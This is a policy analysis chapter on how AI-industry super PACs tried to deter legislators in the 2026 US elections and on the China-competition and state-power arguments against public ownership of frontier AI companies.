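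The Sanders bill would face more resistance at nearly every stage. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress. That control is about to end, but many Democrats who would vote for safety testing have never endorsed taking half of a company. Because the bill is a tax, it would go to the committees that write tax law, where companies outside AI would also have reason to oppose the precedent. If Democrats used reconciliation to avoid the 60-vote rule, they would still need the president's signature, and the courts would then have to decide whether the tax was a taking of property that requires compensation. Trump's interest in government stakes makes him less predictable than an ordinary Republican president, though he has backed nothing close to a compulsory half share. His term ends in January 2029, and the winner of the 2028 election will then hold the veto.

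## Super PACs and the attempt to deter legislators

Lobbyists have to deal with whoever holds office, but election spending can change who that is. Fear of that spending can also change how legislators behave, even when nobody loses a seat. Deterring legislators costs less than replacing them, because one expensive defeat can worry every legislator who watched it. In August 2025, AI investors and executives began building a fund that could be used this way, on a model the cryptocurrency industry had tried a year earlier.

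### How a super PAC works

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Two court rulings from 2010 removed the limits on raising and spending. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court let corporations spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. An appeals court then held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that donors may give any amount to a group that only spends independently.

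In the 2026 elections, an individual could give a candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million to one AI super PAC, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs spend most of their money on advertisements for or against a candidate. Their money buys less airtime than a campaign's, because federal law entitles candidates to a television station's lowest rates in the weeks before an election, while super PACs pay the market price.

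Super PACs must report their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that doesn't reveal where its own money came from. Campaigners call this "dark money". *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on election spending, finds that AI developers and a few of their executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterms.

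### The crypto industry's example

Fairshake is the crypto industry's main super PAC. Its largest donors in 2024 were the trading platform Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes its method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who want stricter rules, and spending generously on allies and possible allies in both parties.

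Early in 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a California congresswoman who was running for the Senate. She came third in the primary. In the autumn Fairshake spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was sceptical of crypto. When he lost, Fairshake took credit almost at once, saying "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

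The rewards cost much less per candidate. White describes a strategy of spreading fairly small sums over races that the industry's candidates were going to win anyway. This rewards loyalty and raises the super PAC's success rate, which Fairshake put at 91 percent for 2024. That figure mostly reflects how well the group picks likely winners, but legislators may take it as a measure of what the money can do.

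In June 2025, 18 Senate Democrats voted for the GENIUS Act, a bill on digital tokens pegged to the dollar that the crypto industry badly wanted. Some may have feared losing their seats as Brown did. But Fairshake had also spent heavily to elect two of the 18, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, and others had been friendly to the industry for years. Deterrence, reward and sincere agreement explain the vote about equally well.

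Fairshake did much worse in 2026. Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him. White finds that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. White thinks much of the group's leverage in Congress came from legislators' fear of its dominance. If so, Brown's win also weakened Fairshake's ability to deter legislators, because the best-known senator that crypto money helped unseat is now back in the Senate.

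### How deterrence is supposed to work

A threat like Fairshake's can stop a nationalization bill only if enough legislators expect an attack for supporting the bill and none for staying quiet. They must also believe the attack would lose them votes, and they must value their seats more than whatever their support would achieve.

An example with invented numbers shows how these beliefs combine. A House member is thinking of co-sponsoring a bill to give the public half of the AI companies. She sees a 30 percent chance that a super PAC would target her for it, and thinks an attack would lower her chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. On average, co-sponsoring would therefore lower her chance of re-election by 3 points. If she values the seat at 100, her expected loss is 3.

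She values the bill's passage at 200, twice as much as her seat. But one more co-sponsor raises its chance of passing by only half a percentage point, so the gain from sponsoring is 1, and she stays silent. A legislator can therefore value a policy above her seat and still give way, because she would be risking the seat for a very small improvement in the policy's chances.

| Change to the example | Expected cost | Expected gain | Decision |
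|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 1 | Stays silent |
| A rival group's spending halves the damage | 1.5 | 1 | Stays silent |
| An attack costs her 2 points, not 10 | 0.6 | 1 | Sponsors |
| The bill is popular at home and adds 4 points | 3 | 5 | Sponsors |
| Her support raises the bill's chance by 5 points | 3 | 10 | Sponsors |

The last row suggests that deterrence works best early. When a bill has few supporters, one more legislator's support makes little difference to its prospects, so she has little reason to take a risk. In a close final vote, her support might decide the outcome, and the same threat would not deter her.

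Early sponsors are also easier to single out. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, spent a little over $8 million against one House candidate in 2026. A fund of $100 million would pay for about 12 such attacks. If 24 members sponsored the bill, each would face a 50 percent chance of being attacked. With 120 sponsors, the chance would drop to 10 percent and the expected loss to 1, no more than the gain. The companies would have to keep the number of sponsors small from the start because they couldn't afford to attack a large group.

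### What advertising can do to a vote

The 10-point loss in the example assumes that a super PAC has more influence than studies of campaigning suggest. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined the results of 49 field experiments in which campaigns reached some randomly chosen voters with visits, calls, mail or advertising and left others alone. Its best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements, most from the 2016 presidential race, on about 34,000 people in a series of survey experiments. On average, an advertisement changed vote choice by less than one percentage point.

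Most general election voters already know which party they prefer, so advertisements are unlikely to change their votes. In a primary, every candidate has the same party label and many are unknown. Kalla and Broockman found signs of persuasion in primaries, and Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) found that television advertising had larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential ones. A Democrat who supports taking half of the AI companies is likely to hold a safe seat where only a primary challenger could remove her, so she would be more vulnerable to advertising than the average results imply.

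Deterrence also depends on how powerful legislators believe advertising is. They may overrate it because none of them wants to risk their own seat to test the research. That belief can weaken when visible attacks fail, as Fairshake's did in Ohio. An attack can also help the targeted candidate by bringing news coverage, sympathetic donors and proof that powerful people dislike the candidate. If the attacker is unpopular enough, the candidate can campaign on the attack.

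### The groups and what they wanted

**Leading the Future** started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Its donors include Andreessen, Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. It wants light national regulation that overrides state laws, and has separate arms for supporting Republicans and Democrats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

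Meta's committees concentrate on state elections. The company set up one for California in August 2025 and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states a month later. In February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. Focusing on states makes sense for a company that wants to prevent state AI laws, but state legislators could not nationalize a frontier AI company in any ordinary sense. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that groups on both sides of the regulation debate were spending in state races by summer 2026.

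**Public First** wants stronger safeguards and exists to counter Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, runs it. He told the Associated Press that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave $20 million (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Sledge reports that Anthropic gave its money to an associated nonprofit on condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First another $1 million.

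The condition restricts only how the donated money is used, so Anthropic's gift can still indirectly increase election spending. If a group had planned to pay for both research papers and attack advertisements, a gift that covers the papers leaves more of its other money for the advertisements. Even if Anthropic truthfully says that it didn't fund election spending, its rivals can reasonably reply that it made more of that spending possible.

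The stated target of these groups was regulation, above all state law, and none of them formed to stop nationalization. Leading the Future began a month before Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill that mentions nationalization, and ten months before Senator Sanders released his. In July 2026 Stan described the pro-industry groups, which by then included Innovation Council Action, as consistently seeking federal preemption and the defeat of legislators who push for tougher rules. The groups might next be used in the later fights over public ownership, since a super PAC can turn to a new subject without anyone's permission and its donors would lose far more from a compulsory half share than from a reporting requirement in New York.

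Leading the Future and Public First spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on television and digital advertisements that largely avoided mentioning AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Voters who saw the advertisements may not have known that AI was the reason for them. This approach can still deter legislators, because a super PAC can attack a candidate over whatever issue moves local voters and other legislators will still know who paid and why.

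### The Alex Bores primary

The clearest attempt to make an example of a legislator was in New York's 12th Congressional District, a wealthy and heavily Democratic part of Manhattan whose congressman, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. Alex Bores, a state assembly member and former computer engineer, was one of the candidates for the Democratic nomination. He had worked for Palantir and said he left over its immigration enforcement work.

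Bores had led the push for the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people. Leading the Future opposed his original bill and accepted the weaker version that became law, but still targeted him. Bores says donors pledged $10 million to stop him. This was a questionable way to deter legislators, since one who compromises and is attacked anyway has less reason to compromise next time.

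Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI, and The Nation's author page *Alex Bores* (2026) summarizes an article in which he argued that every other politician would learn from the outcome of the race. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged about $3.5 million to help him, citing what he called OpenAI's threats "to make examples of candidates". Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, replied that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds were trying to buy Bores a seat. Rival candidates called Bores a pawn in a corporate battle, and one of them, Jack Schlossberg, told him he was in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

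Published totals for the race run from about $21 million to $27 million.

| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, six days before the vote | $7.6 million | more than $10 million, plus $3.5 million pledged | about $21 million |
| Sledge, from federal records | not given separately | not given separately | $21.3 million |
| Stan, after the November election | more than $8.1 million | about $15 million | about $23 million |

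The highest figure comes from a Greek news article, hashmag.gr's *Ο πόλεμος μεσολάβησης των 27 εκατομμυρίων δολαρίων για τον Άλεξ Μπόρες*, which calls the contest a $27 million proxy war that ended in a draw. The totals differ partly because spending continued in the last week and partly because they count different groups. Sledge includes only the Leading the Future and Public First networks. Adding Larsen's pledge to Stan's figures gives a little under $27 million, which may explain the Greek headline's figure.

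Whichever total is right, the AI money on Bores's side was considerably larger than the AI money against him, but he came second in the June 23 primary to Micah Lasher, a fellow assembly member. Leading the Future is hard to credit with the defeat, because its opponents outspent it by almost two to one and Lasher had Nadler's endorsement in Nadler's own district. The attacks could have cost Bores some votes and the publicity could have gained him others, but the result alone doesn't show how much either mattered. Bot Mutiny notes that Bores later told The Intercept the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

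The winner, Lasher, had supported the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. Carson had said before the vote that Public First was comfortable with him, adding, "We win either way." Leading the Future spent more than $8 million, and the effect on votes in Congress was to replace one supporter of AI safety law with another. Fairshake's campaign against Katie Porter had a similar result, as the California seat went to Adam Schiff, who now sponsors the MONITOR Act.

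Ambitious legislators may still have learned from the race that it is safe to vote for AI regulation but dangerous to write it, since Lasher voted for the same law as Bores and drew no comparable attack. That would matter for nationalization, because a bill needs someone to write it and fight for it long before it needs a majority. It would matter less if the next author expected help from Public First or someone like Larsen, though Public First campaigns for safeguards and might not spend anything on a candidate who wants the state to take half of Anthropic.

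### The general election

The AI groups spent much less after the primaries. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than two fifths of it on Bores, but only $8.5 million on the general election by late October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Leading the Future spent $7.4 million of this and still reported $34 million in cash. The article also reports that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance specialists told The Intercept that the groups had realized how far the public had turned against AI.

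The exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won. Rouhandeh (2026) reported in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that AI booster groups had given Graham more than three times as much support as any other candidate in the country. The $4.8 million is hard to reconcile with Sledge's 5 percent, which would be only about $3 million of the two networks' spending at that point. Sledge may have classified South Carolina as safe for Republicans, or some of the money may have come later.

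AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to White's tracker, which Stan cites. That total includes groups that often worked against each other. Rouhandeh puts the pro-industry share at just over $29 million by late October, with $18.5 million spent to help Republicans and $11 million to help Democrats. Leading the Future finished with a little over $20 million left, so it did not stop spending for lack of money.

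Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, likewise concludes that the pro-industry groups struggled to turn money into victories. But Republicans did badly almost everywhere that night, and those Public First supported lost too. If candidates on both sides of the AI question lost because they were Republicans, their defeats are poor evidence of how AI money affects elections.

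Victories in safe seats are equally poor evidence, for the same reason that Fairshake's 74 wins out of 74 are. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on seats where its candidate was never in danger of losing. Sledge suggests that it may have wanted to gain a few allies in Congress, since a few members who can stop a regulation may be as useful as members who can pass one. Legislators from safe seats also tend to stay long enough to chair the committees where a bill can be stopped.

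There is experimental evidence that donors get better access to congressional officials. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local constituents. Senior officials attended three to four times as often when the request identified the constituents as donors. These donors had given directly to campaigns, which a super PAC may not do, but a legislator can easily learn who paid for $500,000 of advertising supporting her. Access doesn't guarantee a vote, but it gives the industry's lobbyists a chance to make their case before a committee acts.

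The donors have begun to doubt the strategy. In October 2026 Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that a few days earlier Brockman had told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, and had called the matter "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports, based on internal messages, that pressure from employees forced his decision.

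Altman's remark deserves some weight because he runs the company whose president was one of the largest donors. But he also had good reason at the time to distance OpenAI from an unpopular campaign. He could judge whether the money was winning races or improving the industry's reputation, and he seems to have been right about both. He was in a worse position to judge whether it deterred legislators, because a legislator who is deterred from writing a bill usually tells nobody why.

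The legislators who did write bills were not obviously frightened. Lori Trahan made her FRONTIER Act less favourable to the industry in November, after more than a year of super PAC spending, and other House members proposed even stricter rules, though all of them face voters every two years. If the main aim was to stop Congress from considering tough regulation, the campaign had failed by the end of 2026.

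A fight over ownership could bring in much larger sums. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, gave more than $400 million in the midterms, according to Curi, about five times what all the AI super PACs spent. Many of his reasons for giving had nothing to do with AI. But the Sanders bill would cost him more than almost anyone, and he could afford several campaigns the size of Leading the Future's. His party lost both chambers in 2026 despite his money, so even a donor on that scale can't count on electing a friendly Congress.

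### Evidence about public ownership bills

No legislator is publicly known to have dropped or softened a public ownership proposal for fear of super PAC spending. Senator Sanders published the text of his bill on June 18, 2026, five days before the Bores primary, when the AI groups' spending was most visible. He asked for half of every large AI company and has not reduced the share since.

Sanders is unusually hard to deter, however. He and Hawley were both re-elected in 2024 and don't face voters again until 2030. Blumenthal's term runs until January 2029. None of the three senators who put public ownership or nationalization into a bill was on the ballot in 2026. Fear of super PACs could be keeping legislators who face voters sooner quiet, but the same pattern could arise without super PACs if very few legislators wanted to nationalize anything.

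Sanders has argued for years that fear of super PACs keeps members of Congress from opposing wealthy interests, and he has pressed the Democratic Party to keep super PAC money out of its primaries. He has served in Congress since 1991 and has presumably heard colleagues admit to this fear in private. He also campaigns against super PACs and benefits if people believe him. His claim is plausible for Congress in general, but it doesn't include an example of a legislator who gave up a plan for public ownership.

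Better evidence of deterrence would be a co-sponsor withdrawing after a super PAC announced a campaign, or a former member or aide describing how they abandoned a draft for that reason. Blumenthal's seat is up for election in November 2028. If he runs again, super PACs will have their first chance to attack a senator for putting the word "nationalization" into an AI bill.

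## The arguments from competition with China and from fear of state power

Legislators who give in to pressure from AI companies still need a reason they can state publicly, and opponents of public ownership offer two. They argue that it would give China the lead in AI, and that a government that owned AI could use it to control its own citizens.

### The argument from China

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

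1. The United States must stay ahead of China in AI.
2. Competing private companies advance faster than a state body would.
3. Public ownership would slow the American companies down.
4. Public ownership would therefore hand China the lead.

OpenAI (2025) argued for the first premise in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. It wrote that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. A month later, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told a House subcommittee that China had caught up, although ten months earlier he had told another committee that American developers were firmly in front. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best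 defence against Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computer systems (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The value of a lead depends on what the two countries are competing for. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that they are mainly trying to sell their technology to the rest of the world, with China favouring cheap, practical applications over the best test scores. In that kind of contest, a company delayed by a few months loses sales, which it can later win back. A delay would matter far more if AI became able to speed up its own development, because a small lead could then grow until nobody could close it.

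Parts of the industry also set the first premise aside when it costs them money. Phenomenal World recounts that in March 2025 no major technology company dared to suggest selling leading AI hardware to China. Within months, Nvidia's chief executive had personally persuaded President Trump to allow sales of the H20 chip. Anthropic has been more consistent. Amodei says it gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell AI services to Chinese-controlled companies.

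The second premise has a good deal of support, since private companies built all the leading American models. Thierer's explanation is that rival firms try different ideas and competition shows which ones work, whereas a state body has to choose in advance. But governments have sometimes moved very fast. The United States had an atomic bomb less than four years after committing to a full programme in December 1941. OpenAI's own submission also lists among China's advantages its ability, as an authoritarian state, to "quickly marshal resources". If central direction helps China, it could presumably help the United States in some respects too.

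Glickman, Kak and Myers West object that promoting national monopolies has not reliably made nations competitive. Two of them run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They are criticizing government support for today's large AI companies, but their objection would apply equally to a single state project.

The third premise is the weakest, because it assumes that every form of public ownership turns a company into a government agency. Senator Sanders's bill would leave the managers, the staff and the competition between companies in place. It could still slow the companies, because investors would put in less money if the Treasury took a half share, and public directors could hold back a product for safety reasons. Thierer, in his June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, adds that officials who co-own AI systems would end up deciding which firms deserve support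 and which technical approaches to develop. That worry is serious for a half share but much less convincing for a passive 5 percent, which gives officials few decisions to make.

Some supporters of public ownership accept the third premise and see it as an advantage. They think AI is moving too fast to be safe, and they would answer the China argument by asking China to slow down as well.

### What the industry has used the argument against

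OpenAI's submission, signed by the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, cites China in support of almost every request. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures and argued that they would benefit China, because states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It asked for federal preemption and protection from liability in return for voluntary cooperation with the government. It also argued that China would train on copyrighted work whatever the law said, so American companies needed to be free to do the same. The other proposals covered export controls, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI, and the submission proposed nothing about ownership of the companies.

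Companies argued along the same lines in testimony to Congress. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025 called "Winning the AI Race", Sam Altman of OpenAI said that complying with 50 sets of state rules would be very difficult, and that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for American leadership. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Thierer made a similar case against state regulation to a House subcommittee that month, citing Democratic governors who had themselves complained of overreach.

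In 2021 and 2022, before the AI boom, the American Edge Project, which Facebook helped fund, ran advertisements warning that antitrust bills would weaken American companies against China. The AI super PACs mostly left AI out of their 2026 advertisements, which may mean they considered the China argument more persuasive to officials than to voters.

Amodei rejected the version of this argument used against state laws in October 2025. He wrote that the real danger to American leadership was selling China chips it couldn't make itself, not a single state law covering only the largest developers. His reply shows that a company can accept the first premise completely and still disagree about what follows for regulation.

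More recently, the argument has been used against public ownership, mainly by the companies' allies. NetChoice's *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization* opposes even a partial government stake, calling the idea "fundamentally un-American" at a time when the global race is intensifying. NetChoice is a trade association whose members include Google and Meta. Thierer likewise argued in his June essay that government ownership would damage national competitiveness, among other things. The frontier AI companies have had less reason to make this argument themselves, since some were discussing a stake with the administration. They could easily adapt the case they made against state laws if a proposal for a compulsory half share came near a vote.

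### How rivalry with China can lead to a government project

If AI matters as much to national security as the first premise implies, officials may decide it is too important to leave to private companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that they would. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that the government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

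Aschenbrenner expects this to happen slowly at first and then suddenly, as it did with the atomic bomb. A few physicists saw early that a bomb was possible, but officials mostly ignored them, and Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. The government acted once most of the relevant scientists agreed. Aschenbrenner expects each new generation of AI models to convince more people, until a frightening demonstration (for example, a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon) or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories forces a decision.

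The project he describes does not require the state to buy any company. He compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading laboratories would merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The Senate would confirm the senior officials, and Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies would join. The plan combines consolidation with soft nationalization, and private companies would be free to develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

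Aschenbrenner calls his claim mainly a prediction, but he also argues that the project would be right. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, points out that this fits oddly with Aschenbrenner's stated faith in the private sector. Aschenbrenner explains that he would almost never support heavy government involvement in an industry, but that working at an AI laboratory persuaded him to make an exception.

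Leicht, in *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, doubts that the government would act so decisively at the right moment. He also expects the laboratories to adapt once they hear predictions like this one. His second point amounts to a forecast of counter-mobilization, since a company that expects the state to take over has time to make itself harder to take over. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions the historical comparison. A secret project makes sense when the government can stop a rival from reproducing some difficult step, but most military technologies have no such step that secrecy alone can protect. As of December 2026 no merged project exists, though Aschenbrenner's deadline is more than a year away.

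The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reached a similar conclusion five months after he did. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, and all 12 members voted to approve the report.

The details are much more favorable to the companies than the name suggests. The commission wanted Congress to authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for federal defense orders, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders before others. It did not propose government ownership. The same report criticizes China for concentrating resources in state-owned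 enterprises, so the commissioners evidently did not favor public ownership.

One of them, Jacob Helberg, was then an adviser to Palantir's Alex Karp, who now warns other executives about nationalization. Helberg may have seen no conflict, because a programme of this kind would give AI companies public money and priority access to scarce equipment while leaving their shareholders' ownership intact. But once Congress has paid for a national project, it can more easily ask why private investors should own the results.

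### What decides between the two conclusions

Aschenbrenner's main reason for a government project is security against theft. If China can copy a model's weights, an American lead lasts only until the next theft, however fast the companies move. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that the laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on a year of research, concludes that China has almost certainly penetrated all the frontier laboratories. It also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

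Suppose, for illustration, that the United States is six months ahead, meaning China would need six months at today's pace to reach the present American level. Suppose also that public ownership slows American progress, while better security slows Chinese progress by leaving less to steal.

| Case | American progress slows by | Chinese progress slows by | American lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
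| Private companies, present security | 0 | 0 | 6 months |
| Public ownership with a small slowdown | 10% | 0 | 3.6 months |
| Public ownership with a large slowdown | 25% | 0 | none |
| Large slowdown, much better security | 25% | 25% | 6 months |
| Small slowdown, much better security | 10% | 25% | 9.6 months |

The China argument rests on the assumption that the last column of the table depends only on American speed. Someone who believes that China relies heavily on stolen American work can support public ownership even while accepting that it would slow the companies by a quarter.

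But the government doesn't need to own a company to protect it from theft. Private defence contractors already follow strict security rules, and Congress could impose similar rules on AI laboratories. State control also doesn't guarantee secrecy. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy of the American one. The risk of theft is therefore a strong argument for government involvement but a weaker one for public ownership.

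Speed depends partly on whether progress is limited by ideas or by computing power. Competition helps to produce ideas, while a merged project could pool chips, so that three equal companies that now train separate models could train one with three times the computing power. OpenAI's submission states that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which means that each tripling adds about the same amount. If a leading developer's computing power quadruples every year, tripling it immediately equals about nine and a half months of growth. The project would get that gain only once. If the merger also permanently slowed progress by 10 percent, the gain would be lost in about eight years, or in a little over three if the slowdown were 25 percent. Pooling is therefore most attractive to people who, like Aschenbrenner, expect the decisive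 period to be short.

The choice also depends on how much one trusts the companies. Aschenbrenner argues that a chief executive who alone controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He adds that the labs' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them, apparently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. He would rather rely on courts, elections and a military chain of command. Opponents of nationalization trust those institutions less, for reasons they give in their second argument.

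### The fear of a state that owns AI

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, made this argument in June 2026, three days after Senator Sanders announced his plan (*David Sacks Warns Govt AI Control Risks 'CCP-Style' System*, 2026). He said he understood why a half share appealed to people, because AI executives kept predicting mass job losses, though he doesn't believe that prediction. But he argued that nationalization would speed up a fusion of companies and government that had already begun. In his view, a government with its own AI could censor and watch people far more thoroughly than one that pressed social media companies to remove posts, because people would learn about the world through the AI.

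Sacks compared this to a central bank digital currency, government-issued electronic money that many conservatives fear would let officials monitor or block purchases. The comparison was shrewd for a Republican audience, because Trump had banned work on such a currency in his first week back in office and the House had passed a bill against it in 2025. But it did not persuade Trump that day. A few hours later, he endorsed government stakes in AI companies and said a partnership with the public would be "a beautiful thing", as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026).

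Thierer applies the same objection to small stakes and profit-sharing deals, including those the companies propose themselves. In his view, all of them rest on the belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He would address the concerns behind them with broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

The case for keeping AI private on these grounds is that companies and governments can check each other. A regulator can punish a company that abuses its users, and a company can refuse an improper request from an official or challenge it in court. If the state owns the company, the official and the executive may answer to the same person. The state would also have a financial reason to regulate gently, which is the problem Schneier and Nathan Sanders warn about.

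China's example supports this argument less than Sacks suggests. OpenAI's submission describes DeepSeek, a private company, as state-controlled and says Chinese law requires it to hand over user data on demand. The Chinese government's power over such companies comes from laws they can't effectively contest, and it would have that power even if it owned none of their shares. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models likewise shows that the American government can press a company hard without owning any of it.

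Public ownership might even add some legal protection. The First Amendment restrains the government but not private companies, which may make their models refuse to discuss any topic. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak counts as part of the government under the First Amendment, because Congress created it for public purposes and the government has permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Under the Sanders bill, the government would appoint about half the directors of companies it did not create, so a court could rule either way on whether those companies count as part of the government. A court might also treat a state-owned model's answers as the government's own speech, which the amendment doesn't restrict.

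Advocates of public ownership reply that private control is unaccountable too. Sanders says billionaires must not dictate the future of AI from behind closed doors. Voters can remove a government, but they have no vote on who runs an AI company, and customers who leave one company can usually only switch to another with similar interests. This reply is strongest when companies' decisions affect people who never chose to use their products, for example by causing job losses or a catastrophic accident. It is weaker on surveillance, because companies, unlike governments, can't arrest the people they spy on.

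AI could also weaken the safeguards that both sides rely on. Aschenbrenner counts on generals to restrain a government with superintelligence by refusing illegal orders. Yet he also warns that chief executives wouldn't need their employees' cooperation once AI had replaced most of the workforce. A president whose AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials wouldn't need their cooperation either. Changing who owns the company does not solve this problem. Requiring several independent people to approve the most dangerous uses would help more, under either private or government ownership.

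### What the talks with China change

American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two countries continued to compete, but they cooperated further after Xi visited Washington in September 2026, announcing a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of what both agreed to call "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

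In November, after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work in practice. Bessent insisted the agreement had nothing to do with competition. That week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

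The companies can therefore still say truthfully that the US government wants to beat China, but it is harder for them to claim that China will never accept any limit. In the numerical example above, the American lead stays at six months if both countries slow down by the same amount. An agreement that achieved this would remove the main drawback of public ownership in the China argument. The talks have produced no such agreement so far, and each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

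An agreement could also increase the government's control over the companies. Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident that a private laboratory has kept secret, so even the September channel would work better if companies had to report incidents. If the two countries then agreed to limit the training of new models, the American government would need inspectors in American laboratories to keep its promise. If officials decided whether each training run could proceed, the arrangement would become soft nationalization.

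### If an international body took control

The China argument assumes that one country would take over its companies while its rival kept developing AI. That assumption might not hold for an international body that included China. A body made up only of American allies, like the coalition Aschenbrenner proposes, would still compete with China. Opponents could say that it would be slower than private companies, and perhaps slower still with several governments in charge. Supporters could reply that it would have more chips and better security.

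If China joined and the body controlled all frontier development in both countries, a slowdown would no longer give China the lead. The companies would need different objections, and could say that China would cheat in secret or gain access to American technology through the shared body. The fear of state power would also change. No single government could easily use the system against its own citizens, but citizens of any one country would find it very hard to vote out the people in charge.

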